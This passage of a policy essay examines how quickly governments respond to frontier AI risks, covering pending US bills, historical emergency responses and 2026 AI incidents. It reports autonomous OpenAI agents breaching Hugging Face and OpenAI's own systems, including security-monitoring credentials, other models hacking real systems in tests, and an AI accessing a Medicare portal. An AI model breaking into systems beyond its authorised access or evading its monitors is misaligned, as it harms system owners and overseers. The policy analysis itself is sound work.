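The GAO's 16 rules were case studies, so four years may not be typical even of important rules. The Yackees' data include only rules that agencies proposed, so they don't show how many rules agencies never attempted because the work looked too daunting. Both findings can be true if routine rules move quickly while expensive, disputed ones move slowly. A rule restricting frontier AI would almost certainly be expensive and disputed. If it took four years while the compression factor was 2, the progress made in that time would equal eight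 years of progress at the old rate.

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended the *Chevron* doctrine, so judges must now decide for themselves which reading of an unclear law is best. This probably makes it riskier for an agency to write rules that apply a law from the 1930s or 1970s to AI. The agency may spend years on a rule and then lose in court, so it may take longer to build its case or not try at all.

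The decision does less damage to new laws. Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion, for instance to decide which models need an audit, and courts then check only that the agency stays within the limits of that power and acts reasonably. But Congress has to agree on those limits beforehand, because it can no longer leave a sentence vague and trust the agency to settle its meaning later. This may lengthen the decision lag for a new AI law but make the resulting rules less likely to be overturned in court.

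### Congress in December 2026

Congress has still not passed a general law on frontier AI. Its current term ends on 3 January 2027, when every bill that has not passed lapses, so sponsors will have to introduce their bills again. These are some of the main proposals:

| Proposal | What it would do | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Require safety assessments, independent audits and incident reports | In the House since July; one of its two authors is rewriting it |
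| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new agency exists | In both chambers since September |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Impose a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state laws | Reported in September |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Require companies to be able to shut down their AI systems | Its sponsor plans to pursue it in the new Congress |
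| Human Control Over AI Act | Ban models capable of recursive self-improvement until safeguards exist | Not yet introduced |
| Limits on chip exports | Tighten controls on sales of advanced chips to China | Under discussion for the annual defence bill |

Most of these entries come from Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes the Senate draft. The chip controls have the best chance of passing soon, because Congress passes a defence bill every year and House leaders of both parties support adding the controls to it.

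Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the FRONTIER Act together, but its bipartisan support is now in doubt. Trahan's new version would add audits and disclosure for recursive self-improvement, and Obernolte has not agreed to her changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The July text covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, so it has the same weakness as the EU's threshold.

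Democrats won both chambers in November and will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They will control the agenda, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so they will need at least four Republicans. President Trump has resisted anything that might hold the AI industry back. If he vetoes a bill, Democrats will need two-thirds of each chamber to override him, which means 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if everyone votes.

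Democrats also disagree among themselves about whether to ban superintelligence or require only testing and reporting. On 4 December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which ideas could become law. If sponsors introduced a bill in January 2027 and it moved as fast as the Take It Down Act, the president would sign it around December 2027. At the AI Act's pace, it would pass in early 2030. Either way, companies might then get another year to prepare.

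### Procedure or disagreement

A legislature may be slow because its procedures take time or because its members disagree. Changing the rules could help with slow procedures, but if members disagree, it would mainly let a narrow majority pass laws sooner, and a later majority could repeal them just as quickly.

The AI Act's history gives a rough idea of how much time procedure takes. The Act entered into force 39 months after it was proposed. Parliament and the member states took 26 of those months to reach their own positions and nearly six more to negotiate with each other, with both periods including argument as well as procedure. The last eight months, after the deal, went mostly to checking the text, formal votes and publication. The Omnibus, a much shorter text, went through that last stage in under three months. Even if the EU could have finished the AI Act as quickly, it would have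 saved only about five months.

In the United States, disagreement explains most failures to pass AI laws. Congress passed the Take It Down Act through its ordinary procedures, and the Senate needed no special procedures to reject a ten-year ban on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. However, a Utah bill on frontier AI cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). A faster procedure would have saved the bill only by letting it pass before the White House objected.

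Procedure still determines how much agreement a bill needs. If a bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, 56 Democrats could pass it without any Republicans. AI also affects security, jobs, energy and consumer protection, so responsibility is spread across committees that rarely act together, as The Straits Times points out. A single AI committee might help, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own powers. Earlier attempts to streamline the process through working groups and new committees have produced little beyond basic proposals and road maps, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*.

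The argument over state laws shows how compromise can help instead. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June 2026, written after the Senate rejected the ten-year ban, that would have overridden state laws for three years. Trahan's November version would let states keep any law stricter than the federal one. Each proposal left states more freedom to regulate than the one before. The latest may attract Democrats who want strong state laws, but it gives technology companies less reason to support a federal law, since they would still face different rules in different states.

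Late technical standards contributed to the delay of the AI Act's high-risk duties. The EU had settled its disagreements and completed its procedures by 2024, but companies still needed the standards, which European standards bodies write in committees of experts, many from industry. The Commission had asked for the standards in May 2023, a year before the Act's final vote, and many were still unfinished when the Omnibus took effect.

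## How fast governments have acted in emergencies and after AI incidents

Governments passed the slow laws when nobody thought the matter was urgent enough to set other work aside. In an emergency, Congress has passed some of its largest laws in about two weeks.

### Two laws in two weeks each

Lehman Brothers, an investment bank, collapsed on 15 September 2008. Five days later the US Treasury sent Congress a three-page proposal to buy up to $700 billion of bad mortgage assets. The House rejected a longer version on 29 September, and the main American share index fell by more points that day than on any previous day. The Senate passed a revised bill on 1 October. The House passed it on 3 October, with 58 more votes in favour than in the first vote, and President Bush signed it that day, 13 days after the Treasury's proposal.

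Anyone with a pension could see the losses, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve had been dealing with failing financial firms for months. Treasury officials had drafted an emergency plan for the banks in April. But congressional leaders won the extra votes partly by adding unrelated tax breaks, including one for makers of children's wooden arrows. The law also gave the Treasury so much discretion that within two weeks it had switched from buying mortgage assets to buying shares in banks. Buying shares was probably a better plan, but it wasn't the one Congress had spent most of its time debating. The programme eventually cost the government about $31 billion, a small part of what Congress had authorised.

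President Trump signed the relief act, worth about $2.2 trillion, on 27 March 2020, 14 days after he declared a national emergency. The Senate had passed it by 96 votes to 0. Many households had their payments by mid-April because the tax authority already had their bank details. Moving this quickly also meant that some money went to the wrong people. The government sent about 1.1 million payments, worth nearly $1.4 billion, to people who had died. The inspector general of the Small Business Administration later estimated that more than $200 billion of the agency's pandemic lending, some of it under later laws, was potentially fraudulent. The agency put the figure far lower.

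Both laws mainly handed out money through existing institutions. That is easier to do quickly than writing rules of conduct for an industry, because few people object to receiving money and the government can recover some mistaken payments. So the two-week record is weak evidence that Congress could write a good AI law that quickly.

### A vaccine in seven months

Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply Covid-19 vaccines, is closer to the AI problem because it involved research and regulation as well as money. The government announced it on 15 May 2020, and the FDA authorised the first vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, on 11 December. The mumps vaccine, previously the fastest to be developed, had taken about four years.

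Before the emergency, scientists had worked for years on messenger RNA and related coronaviruses, so one vaccine candidate was ready within days after the virus's genetic sequence was published in January. The government then paid companies to manufacture doses before anyone knew whether they worked, which let production and trials run at the same time. Pfizer took no federal development money but had an order worth $1.95 billion. The FDA could use an emergency power that Congress had granted long before. The virus was also spreading so widely that trials gathered enough cases in months.

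The programme cost roughly $18 billion in its first year, including money for vaccines that arrived late or not at all. Quality failures at a contractor's plant in Baltimore led to the destruction of nearly 400 million doses' worth of vaccine. Officials had planned less carefully for the last step, giving people the vaccine. They hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of December, but only about three million had received a dose by then.

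Critics still argue about the weeks before authorisation. Pfizer announced on 9 November that its vaccine worked, but the FDA's outside advisers did not meet until 10 December, 31 days later. Pfizer did not apply until 20 November, because the FDA wanted about two months of safety data after the second dose for at least half the participants. FDA staff spent the remaining 20 days checking the trial data for themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that the FDA's 15-day notice rule was also partly to blame, though the rule allows shorter notice in exceptional circumstances.

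Comparing the FDA with Britain's regulator gives a better estimate of the avoidable delay. The British regulator had been reviewing Pfizer's data in stages since October and authorised the vaccine on 2 December, nine days before the FDA. More than 2,000 Americans a day were dying of Covid-19 at the time. Authorising the vaccine nine days earlier would have saved some lives, though fewer than were lost in those nine days, because doses were scarce and took weeks to protect people. FDA officials argued that people would refuse a vaccine if they thought the review had been rushed.

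### A pause before any harm

Biologists acted on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, before it had hurt anyone. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments until they understood the risks better. As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied. In February 1975 a conference at Asilomar, California, replaced the pause with provisional safety rules, and the National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in June 1976.

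That was 23 months after the letter, about as long as an ordinary law takes. The delay did little damage because the riskiest experiments had stopped in the meantime. Agreement was unusually easy to reach because few laboratories could do the work, most of the scientists knew one another, and hardly anyone was making money from it yet. The NIH also paid for much of the research, so it could make the guidelines a condition of its grants without a new law, though private companies never had to follow them. Some research was delayed, and the rules turned out to be stricter than necessary, but the NIH relaxed them within a few years.

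### From Mythos to a secret testing programme

The American response to AI models that are good at hacking began with Anthropic's launch of Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. MeriTalk's *Trump Signs AI Executive Order Seeking Oversight of Frontier Models* reports that officials soon cited Claude Mythos Preview as evidence that the threat had changed. The recognition lag was therefore close to zero, at least measured from the day the public found out.

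The Trump administration took 56 days to decide on an executive order on frontier AI models. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early draft would have made government vetting mandatory before release. President Trump was due to sign a later version on 21 May but postponed it that day because he disliked parts of it and did not want to weaken the United States against China (Reuters' *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models* (2026)). When he signed the order on 2 June, the review period had shrunk from 90 days to 30. The final 12 days of delay therefore came from a disagreement about substance and led to a weaker order.

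The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary programme. The head of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Under one clause, this part of the order does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval.

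The White House met its deadline of 1 August, 116 days after the Mythos announcement. If AI's time horizon doubles every four months, it nearly doubles in that time. This was very fast by the standards of the previous section, but it is hard to say what took effect. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials would not disclose the contents of the programme, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Around the start of November, the administration declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite an agreement it made in September (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). There are good reasons to keep the contents of a hacking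 test secret, but they don't obviously apply to whether any companies are using it.

### A binding order in one evening

The government acted much faster when it used its existing power over exports. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic published its safety report on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including its own employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone.

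The order was based on a report that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The report came from Amazon, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that the letter gave no details, that the technique had exposed only a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but the government never published its evidence. It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

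In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on future releases and report any malicious activity, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). During the same weeks, OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he didn't mind extensive testing but disliked "the government picking the customers" (CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*).

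This was a real restriction, and it came within hours of the decision. It also relied on evidence that nobody outside could examine, and it cut off a model that, by Anthropic's account, had been deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Export controls are an awkward tool for the purpose because they govern who may have access to a model, whereas the next incident came from models a company was testing itself.

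### The Hugging Face breach

Two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face later dated the intrusion to 9–13 July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), when it could tell that an autonomous AI system was responsible but not whose it was. It had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

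OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible and announced it the next day (OpenAI, 2026). It then brought in the research groups METR and Redwood Research to assess how the models had behaved. OpenAI and both groups published their reports on 26 August, 36 days after the announcement (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI disclosed in its report that the agents had also broken into its internal systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from its own security monitoring. The company had seen warning signs weeks before the breach (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

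Congress reacted slowly. On 9 September, 50 days after OpenAI's announcement, Senator Josh Hawley told Altman that a subcommittee he leads was investigating, and Senator Richard Blumenthal separately requested information, Hindustan Times reported. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House accord, a voluntary agreement under which internal teams and outside auditors check models' safety.

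A researcher's resignation, rather than the breach, may have prompted these actions. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry on 8 September, saying publicly that he was frightened. His warning spread widely. Hawley wrote his letter the next day, and the accord followed within three weeks. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) also places Trump's policy changes after the resignation. Politicians apparently reacted more to Coxon's warning than to seven weeks of evidence about the attack.

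The accord is still not fully in place. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to have an internal team and an external auditor by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by then (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). As of November, the administration had not said how it would monitor the accord. In October, three federal agencies published ten practices for handling incidents during training and testing, including notifying the government. Like the accord, these practices are voluntary (ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*).

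As of early December, the federal government had imposed no binding duty on AI developers since the breach. AP reported on 4 December that mandatory incident reporting was still a proposal. The strongest restraints came from the companies, which paused some of their own work.

### The Medicare portal

In Australia, most of the delay in responding to an AI incident came before the government knew about it. An AI system gained access to a portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. Nobody told the government until 10 September, 84 days later. A hearing took place 26 days after that, on 6 October.

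A hearing can inform a decision but does not restrict anyone, so it did not end the response lag. Even if the government had chosen a measure on the day of the hearing and enforced it that night, the response would have taken 12 weeks, longer than the Americans took to decide on their testing programme.

| Event | Time until the government knew | Time to a decision | Time to take effect | Outcome |
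|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview announced, 7 April | None, at the latest | 56 days | 60 days | Voluntary testing |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 safety report, 9 June | At most 3 days | Included in the 3 days | Same evening | Binding order, lifted after 18 days |
| Hugging Face breach, from 9 July | 7 days; 12 to learn whose models | 70 days | 124 days, if companies meet the January date | Voluntary accord |
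| Medicare portal, 18 June | 84 days | 26 days to a hearing | – | Hearing |

The Hugging Face row measures the decision from OpenAI's announcement to the accord, a total of 206 days. That figure is generous as a measure of the response to the breach alone, given the other events in September.

### Who tells the government

In all four cases, governments depended on companies for information. Anthropic chose when to announce Mythos Preview, Amazon passed on the warning about Fable, and Hugging Face reported the breach of its own systems. After that breach, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during tests. Some of Anthropic's incidents dated back to April, but it did not disclose them until 30 July. IAPS, a think tank that studies AI policy, points out in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* that officials and the public learn of such events only through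 voluntary disclosure. It wanted Congress to ask whether OpenAI had noticed the breach before Hugging Face did, and whether OpenAI had any rule about when to tell the authorities.

The US government has little capacity to assess AI models itself. The Associated Press found that the American centre that tests them receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. The centre's director lost the job within days of being hired in April, his replacement resigned after a few months, and it has had no permanent head since. It has also stopped publishing its assessments. In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, Kornbluh (2026), who writes for the AI Accountability Project, contrasts the centre's budget with the $2.1 billion that the FDA spends on overseeing drugs. The two industries differ greatly in size and number of products, but $10 million is too little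 for the centre to monitor several frontier developers independently.

More money would not give the government earlier access to unreleased models. Under the voluntary programme, the government gets up to 30 days with a model before the developer releases it to partners. By then, the developer may have been running the model internally for months, with the model able to use tools and computers. The June order lets developers approach the government earlier, about models still in development, but nothing requires them to. The testing programme would therefore have been little help against the Hugging Face breach unless OpenAI had volunteered the unreleased model before starting its own tests.

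### Would reporting deadlines have helped?

Several laws already require developers to report serious incidents within a set time after discovering them.

| Rule | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
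| EU code of practice for the most capable models, which developers may sign | 2 to 15 days; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach |

These deadlines would hardly have sped up disclosure in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI went public a day after it identified its own agents, within even New York's 72-hour limit. For the 11 days before that, OpenAI did not know what its agents had done, so it could not have reported it. The rules might still have an indirect effect if companies monitored their models more closely for fear of missing a deadline.

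How much a reporting deadline would have helped in the Medicare case depends on when the developer learned of the access. If it knew on the first day, it would have had to tell someone 69 days sooner under a 15-day deadline and 81 days sooner under a 72-hour deadline. If it discovered the access only in early September, while reviewing old records, neither deadline would have changed much.

The definitions of a reportable incident are a bigger weakness than the reporting deadlines. SB 53 covers loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a model's deception of its developer only if it clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. A break-in that injures nobody may meet neither condition. Reports also go to California's emergency services office, which has no duty to pass them on to the Australian government.

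A duty to report near misses would have been more useful. OpenAI's warning signs came weeks before the breach, and a government that knew about them could at least have asked what the company was doing about its test environment. Aviation regulators have long collected such reports, reasoning that near misses are far more common than crashes and have similar causes. According to Kornbluh, Democratic representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican representative Celeste Maloy have proposed mandatory reporting of safety incidents. How much this would help depends largely on whether it covers incidents that did no harm.

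### What AI has in common with earlier emergencies

Some of the conditions that made earlier responses fast are present for AI. The Commerce Department showed in June that it has a power it can use overnight, and CISA issued its three-day patching order eight days after Trump signed the executive order. Money is hardly an obstacle either, since the testing centre's budget could rise a hundredfold and still be less than a tenth of Warp Speed's first-year cost. Researchers have studied how to test and contain models, but none of their work is as close to a finished product as the vaccine research was in January 2020.

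AI has not yet caused enough harm to produce agreement. The 2026 incidents alarmed specialists but affected ordinary people very little. In 2008, the House rejected the financial rescue bill, then passed it comfortably after a one-day fall in share prices helped to change members' votes. A visible AI disaster would probably lead Congress to act quickly too. What it passed would depend on the plans available that week. The Treasury already had a plan in 2008, and after an AI disaster the companies with most of the expertise on AI would gladly supply one.

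Reacting fast helps if the country can recover from the first disaster. Governments can recapitalise banks, and Covid vaccines could still protect people after the deaths of early 2020. Fast reaction helps much less against the harms that worry MacAskill and Moorhouse, such as a seizure of power, because the government that would have to react might no longer be in charge.

Responding after harm begins also fails when the harm happens quickly enough. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about four days and ended before law enforcement is known to have heard of it. If Congress had known from the first hour and moved as fast as it did in 2008, it would have passed a law nine days after the attack ended. Of the four historical responses, only the recombinant-DNA pause came before any harm, and scientists started it without waiting for the government.

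## Ways to shorten the government's response

Since the Hugging Face breach, members of Congress, state officials and AI companies have proposed many ways to respond faster. Under most of these proposals, slow work such as writing standards and deciding who may give orders would happen before an incident.

### Learning of a danger sooner

A government would learn of dangers sooner if its own evaluators worked with new models all the time, including models that companies have not released. Similarly, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s, and it moves them every few years so that they don't grow too close to the staff they watch.

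The two best-known government testing bodies for AI have no such access. The American one, formerly CAISI, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It can't compel a developer to hand over a model, and Congress has never formally authorised it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. If each specialist costs $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, its budget of about $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computers. The UK's AI Security Institute gave its budget in 2025 as £66 million a year and had more than 100 technical staff. It also has no legal power to demand a model and relies on agreements with developers.

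According to FedScoop, the draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June would write the American centre into law, give it $100 million a year for three years and have it monitor AI progress as well as test models. AISI already does some of this monitoring. In February it sharply reduced its estimate from three months earlier of the doubling time for cyber tasks, which showed ministers that they had less time than they thought.

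More money does not give the government access to AI models, so other proposals would require that access. Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy published an outline of their SAFE AI Act on 19 November. It includes civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Kornbluh reports that government-assigned testers would check models before release or broad internal use. Checking models before internal use matters because one of the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased.

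A separate bill would require developers to report dangerous incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days, and Commerce would have to tell congressional leaders about the worst within 48 hours. Reportable incidents would include a model's attempts to evade oversight or resist shutdown (Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*). The bill would therefore cover many near misses, which California's SB 53 leaves out. An expert panel advising California's governor, Gavin Newsom, wants to cut that state's usual reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours and require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development (CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*).

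Access is of limited use without good tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the most important requirements in one blueprint for federal rules, such as evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, rely on methods that don't yet exist. Even after 11 weeks with Anthropic's data, METR could give only a wide range for the company's speed-up.

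### Deciding before the test

The decision lag shrinks most if a legislature decides in advance what a given test result will trigger. Stock exchanges do this with circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when prices fall by a set amount. On 9 March 2020, American share trading stopped for 15 minutes soon after opening because the S&P 500 had fallen 7%.

On 10 November, Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act, a bill that would work similarly for AI. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the steps. Suppose the act were in force and a developer had finished a model that could break into hospital networks by itself. The discovery on day 20 and the content of the recommendations are invented for this example.

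| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer gives the National Security Agency (NSA) the model, with details of its training, safety tests and planned release |
| 20 | An NSA test shows that the model can break into a hospital network |
| 30 | The NSA ends its review and recommends that the developer block such requests |
| 30 | The developer generally may not release the model until it has done so |
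| 60 | Latest date for the last two steps, if the NSA extends its review |

The duty would apply to the developer 10 days after the test result, or 40 days after it with the extension. If AI's time horizon doubles every four months, it grows 1.2-fold in 30 days and 1.4-fold in 60 days, compared with 64-fold during a two-year legislative process.

Setting up the trigger would take much longer. Congress would have to pass the bill, and the Commerce Department would have to write regulations before the NSA could review anything. If the bill moved as fast as the Take It Down Act and Commerce then needed a year, the first review would start around the end of 2028. A trigger therefore wouldn't help with the next dangerous model, though it would help a great deal with those that come after the rules are ready. This trigger would also miss a model that a company used only internally, since the review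 comes before release.

Automatic measures work best when they are easy to reverse, because a capability test, unlike a share index, can be wrong. Suppose that one model in 50 is dangerous, and that a test catches 90% of dangerous models but also flags 5% of safe ones. Among 1,000 models, it would flag 18 of the 20 dangerous ones and 49 of the 980 safe ones, so only 27% of the flagged models would be dangerous. A flag would therefore be a good reason to hold a model back for a second test, but a poor reason to ban it.

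Governments could also respond to a warning faster if an agency could change which models need testing without a new law. A 2025 bill in Congress wrote a threshold of 10^26 training operations into its text, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, so Congress would have to pass another law to change it. The AI Incident Reporting Act would let the Commerce Department set the threshold. In California, the July 2025 version of SB 53 would have given the attorney general a similar power to update the definition of a "large developer", as the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) noted. Under the final law, a state department only recommends changes each year, and the legislature has to enact them. Legislators may be right to be careful, because lobbyists could persuade an agency to raise the threshold.

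### Deadlines with consequences

Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies to define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. Laboratories that handle dangerous germs already follow a similar system. Kelly would give the agencies six months, but a deadline alone can achieve little. The White House science office missed its deadline for replacing its DNA rules by 15 months.

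Kornbluh proposes adding default rules that take effect if an agency misses its deadline, as Congress did for hazardous waste in 1984. That law gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a series of deadlines for setting standards on how to treat these wastes. If the EPA had set no standard for a waste by 8 May 1990, companies could no longer put it in landfill. Chemical companies feared that ban more than the standards, so they wanted the EPA to finish. It issued the last large set of standards on the final day. Congress had chosen a milder default for some earlier deadlines, and the EPA left many of the wastes they covered until 1990. The rush may have led to mistakes in the last rule. In 1992 a federal appeals court struck down parts of it for letting companies dilute some wastes without treating them properly.

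Under the American AI Security Act, a developer may release a model if the government doesn't finish its review in time. Similarly, American drug regulation lets a company start its first trial in people 30 days after applying unless the FDA objects. The AI rule protects developers from delays at an understaffed agency, but it also means that such an agency lets dangerous models through. If developers had to wait for the review to finish, they would have a reason to lobby for more government testers. But officials could then block a model by doing nothing, and hospitals would have to wait longer for better security tools.

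### Emergency orders

When a danger can't wait for a review, somebody needs the power to stop a model at once. Several proposals would create that power.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | Grounds | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | A fast hearing, then the courts |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | Possible catastrophic harm | Consultation with Commerce and the director of national intelligence |
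| California expert report | State officials | Imminent catastrophe or serious risk of losing control | Court review; the mildest sufficient measure |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries | The judge decides first |

The Foundation for American Innovation explains that under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could suspend a model's development as well as its release, and would have to justify the order at a hearing. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, lists two further provisions: fines of up to $10 million per violation per day, and a rule making these orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a model on such grounds. The government could then no longer use export controls for this purpose, as it did against Anthropic in June.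 *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes the Homeland Security power.

California's proposed shutdown order would take effect immediately, and the developer could ask a court to suspend it. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials would have to lift the order once the danger passed and investigate afterwards. The legislature would have to approve the proposal. Anthropic's bill sets a much higher bar and requires that the risk come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no disclosed incident has yet done damage on the scale the bill requires. Requiring a judge's approval beforehand guards against misuse but delays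 the order by hours or days. When the danger is imminent, it seems better to let the order take effect first and hear the developer within days, provided the government must show its evidence.

### One committee instead of eight

Obernolte and Trahan's June draft covered so many subjects that up to eight House committees would have handled it. The two split it into 11 bills. The science committee approved the bills sent to it over the summer, but by mid-September none of those had reached the House floor (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

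A single committee for AI could avoid some of this delay. Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026) calls for a joint committee of both chambers, which Senator Chris Van Hollen also supports. The time saved would depend largely on the committee's powers. Senator Ben Ray Luján's version would hold hearings and make recommendations but leave legislation to the existing committees (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). A bill might then still have to pass through nine committees. A committee that took over AI legislation would save more time, but Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the commerce committee, told reporters that removing AI from committees like his "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

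In 2011, Congress gave a joint committee of twelve members until 23 November to agree on cuts to the deficit. Both chambers would vote on the committee's plan without amendments, and automatic spending cuts would follow if it failed. Congress had designed these cuts to be unpleasant enough to force a deal, but the members could not agree, and the cuts began in March 2013. The fast procedure and the threat of automatic cuts were not enough to produce a majority for a better plan.

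### Auditors, sandboxes and temporary rules

A government can save years of hiring by licensing private auditors to check compliance with its rules. In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed laws to create a framework for independent verifiers of AI systems and a registry of AI auditors, and ordered agencies to speed up both, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). His expert panel wants licensed auditors to examine the largest developers continuously and give the state unredacted findings, whereas METR could not publish unredacted findings about Anthropic.

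Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* points out that no independent market for such audits exists yet, so the government would have to do the first ones itself. Relying on private auditors before there are enough of them can cause delays. The EU, for example, uses approved private bodies to certify many medical devices. When it tightened its rules, there were too few of these bodies to do the work, and in 2023 it had to postpone deadlines to as late as the end of 2028.

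Auditors also need to stay independent of the companies they examine. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that evaluators feel "soft pressure" to keep AI companies willing to work with them. The expert panel suggests that the state might choose the auditor instead of the company. Esther Duflo and colleagues found good evidence for this in an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and checked some of their work, the auditors reported much more truthfully and the factories polluted less.

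Regulators can also learn about a new product before they write general rules by running a sandbox, in which a firm tries the product on a limited scale under supervision, sometimes with relief from particular rules. Britain's financial regulator opened one in 2016. Sandboxes suit a payment app with a few hundred trial customers better than a powerful AI model, because testing the model may itself be dangerous, as Hugging Face discovered.

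Temporary rules save time by lowering the stakes of a mistake. The United States has used them against new street drugs since 1984, and the government can now ban a drug on 30 days' notice for up to two years, then extend the ban for up to one more. Chemists responded by altering the molecules, so in 2018 the government temporarily banned a whole family of substances related to fentanyl. Congress kept extending that ban until it made it permanent in July 2025. Legislators have to vote to renew a rule that expires, but they can do so without reviewing the evidence again.

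### AI in government offices

Governments might also use AI to do their own work faster. Vaintrob (2025), in *The AI Adoption Gap*, argues that the US government was falling behind companies in adopting AI. Private-sector job advertisements were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI, and the Defense Department accounted for 70% to 90% of federal AI contracts. She blames old computer systems, scarce specialists, slow procurement and staff who gain little from taking risks. A government that adopts AI late may do so in a crisis, with little time for testing.

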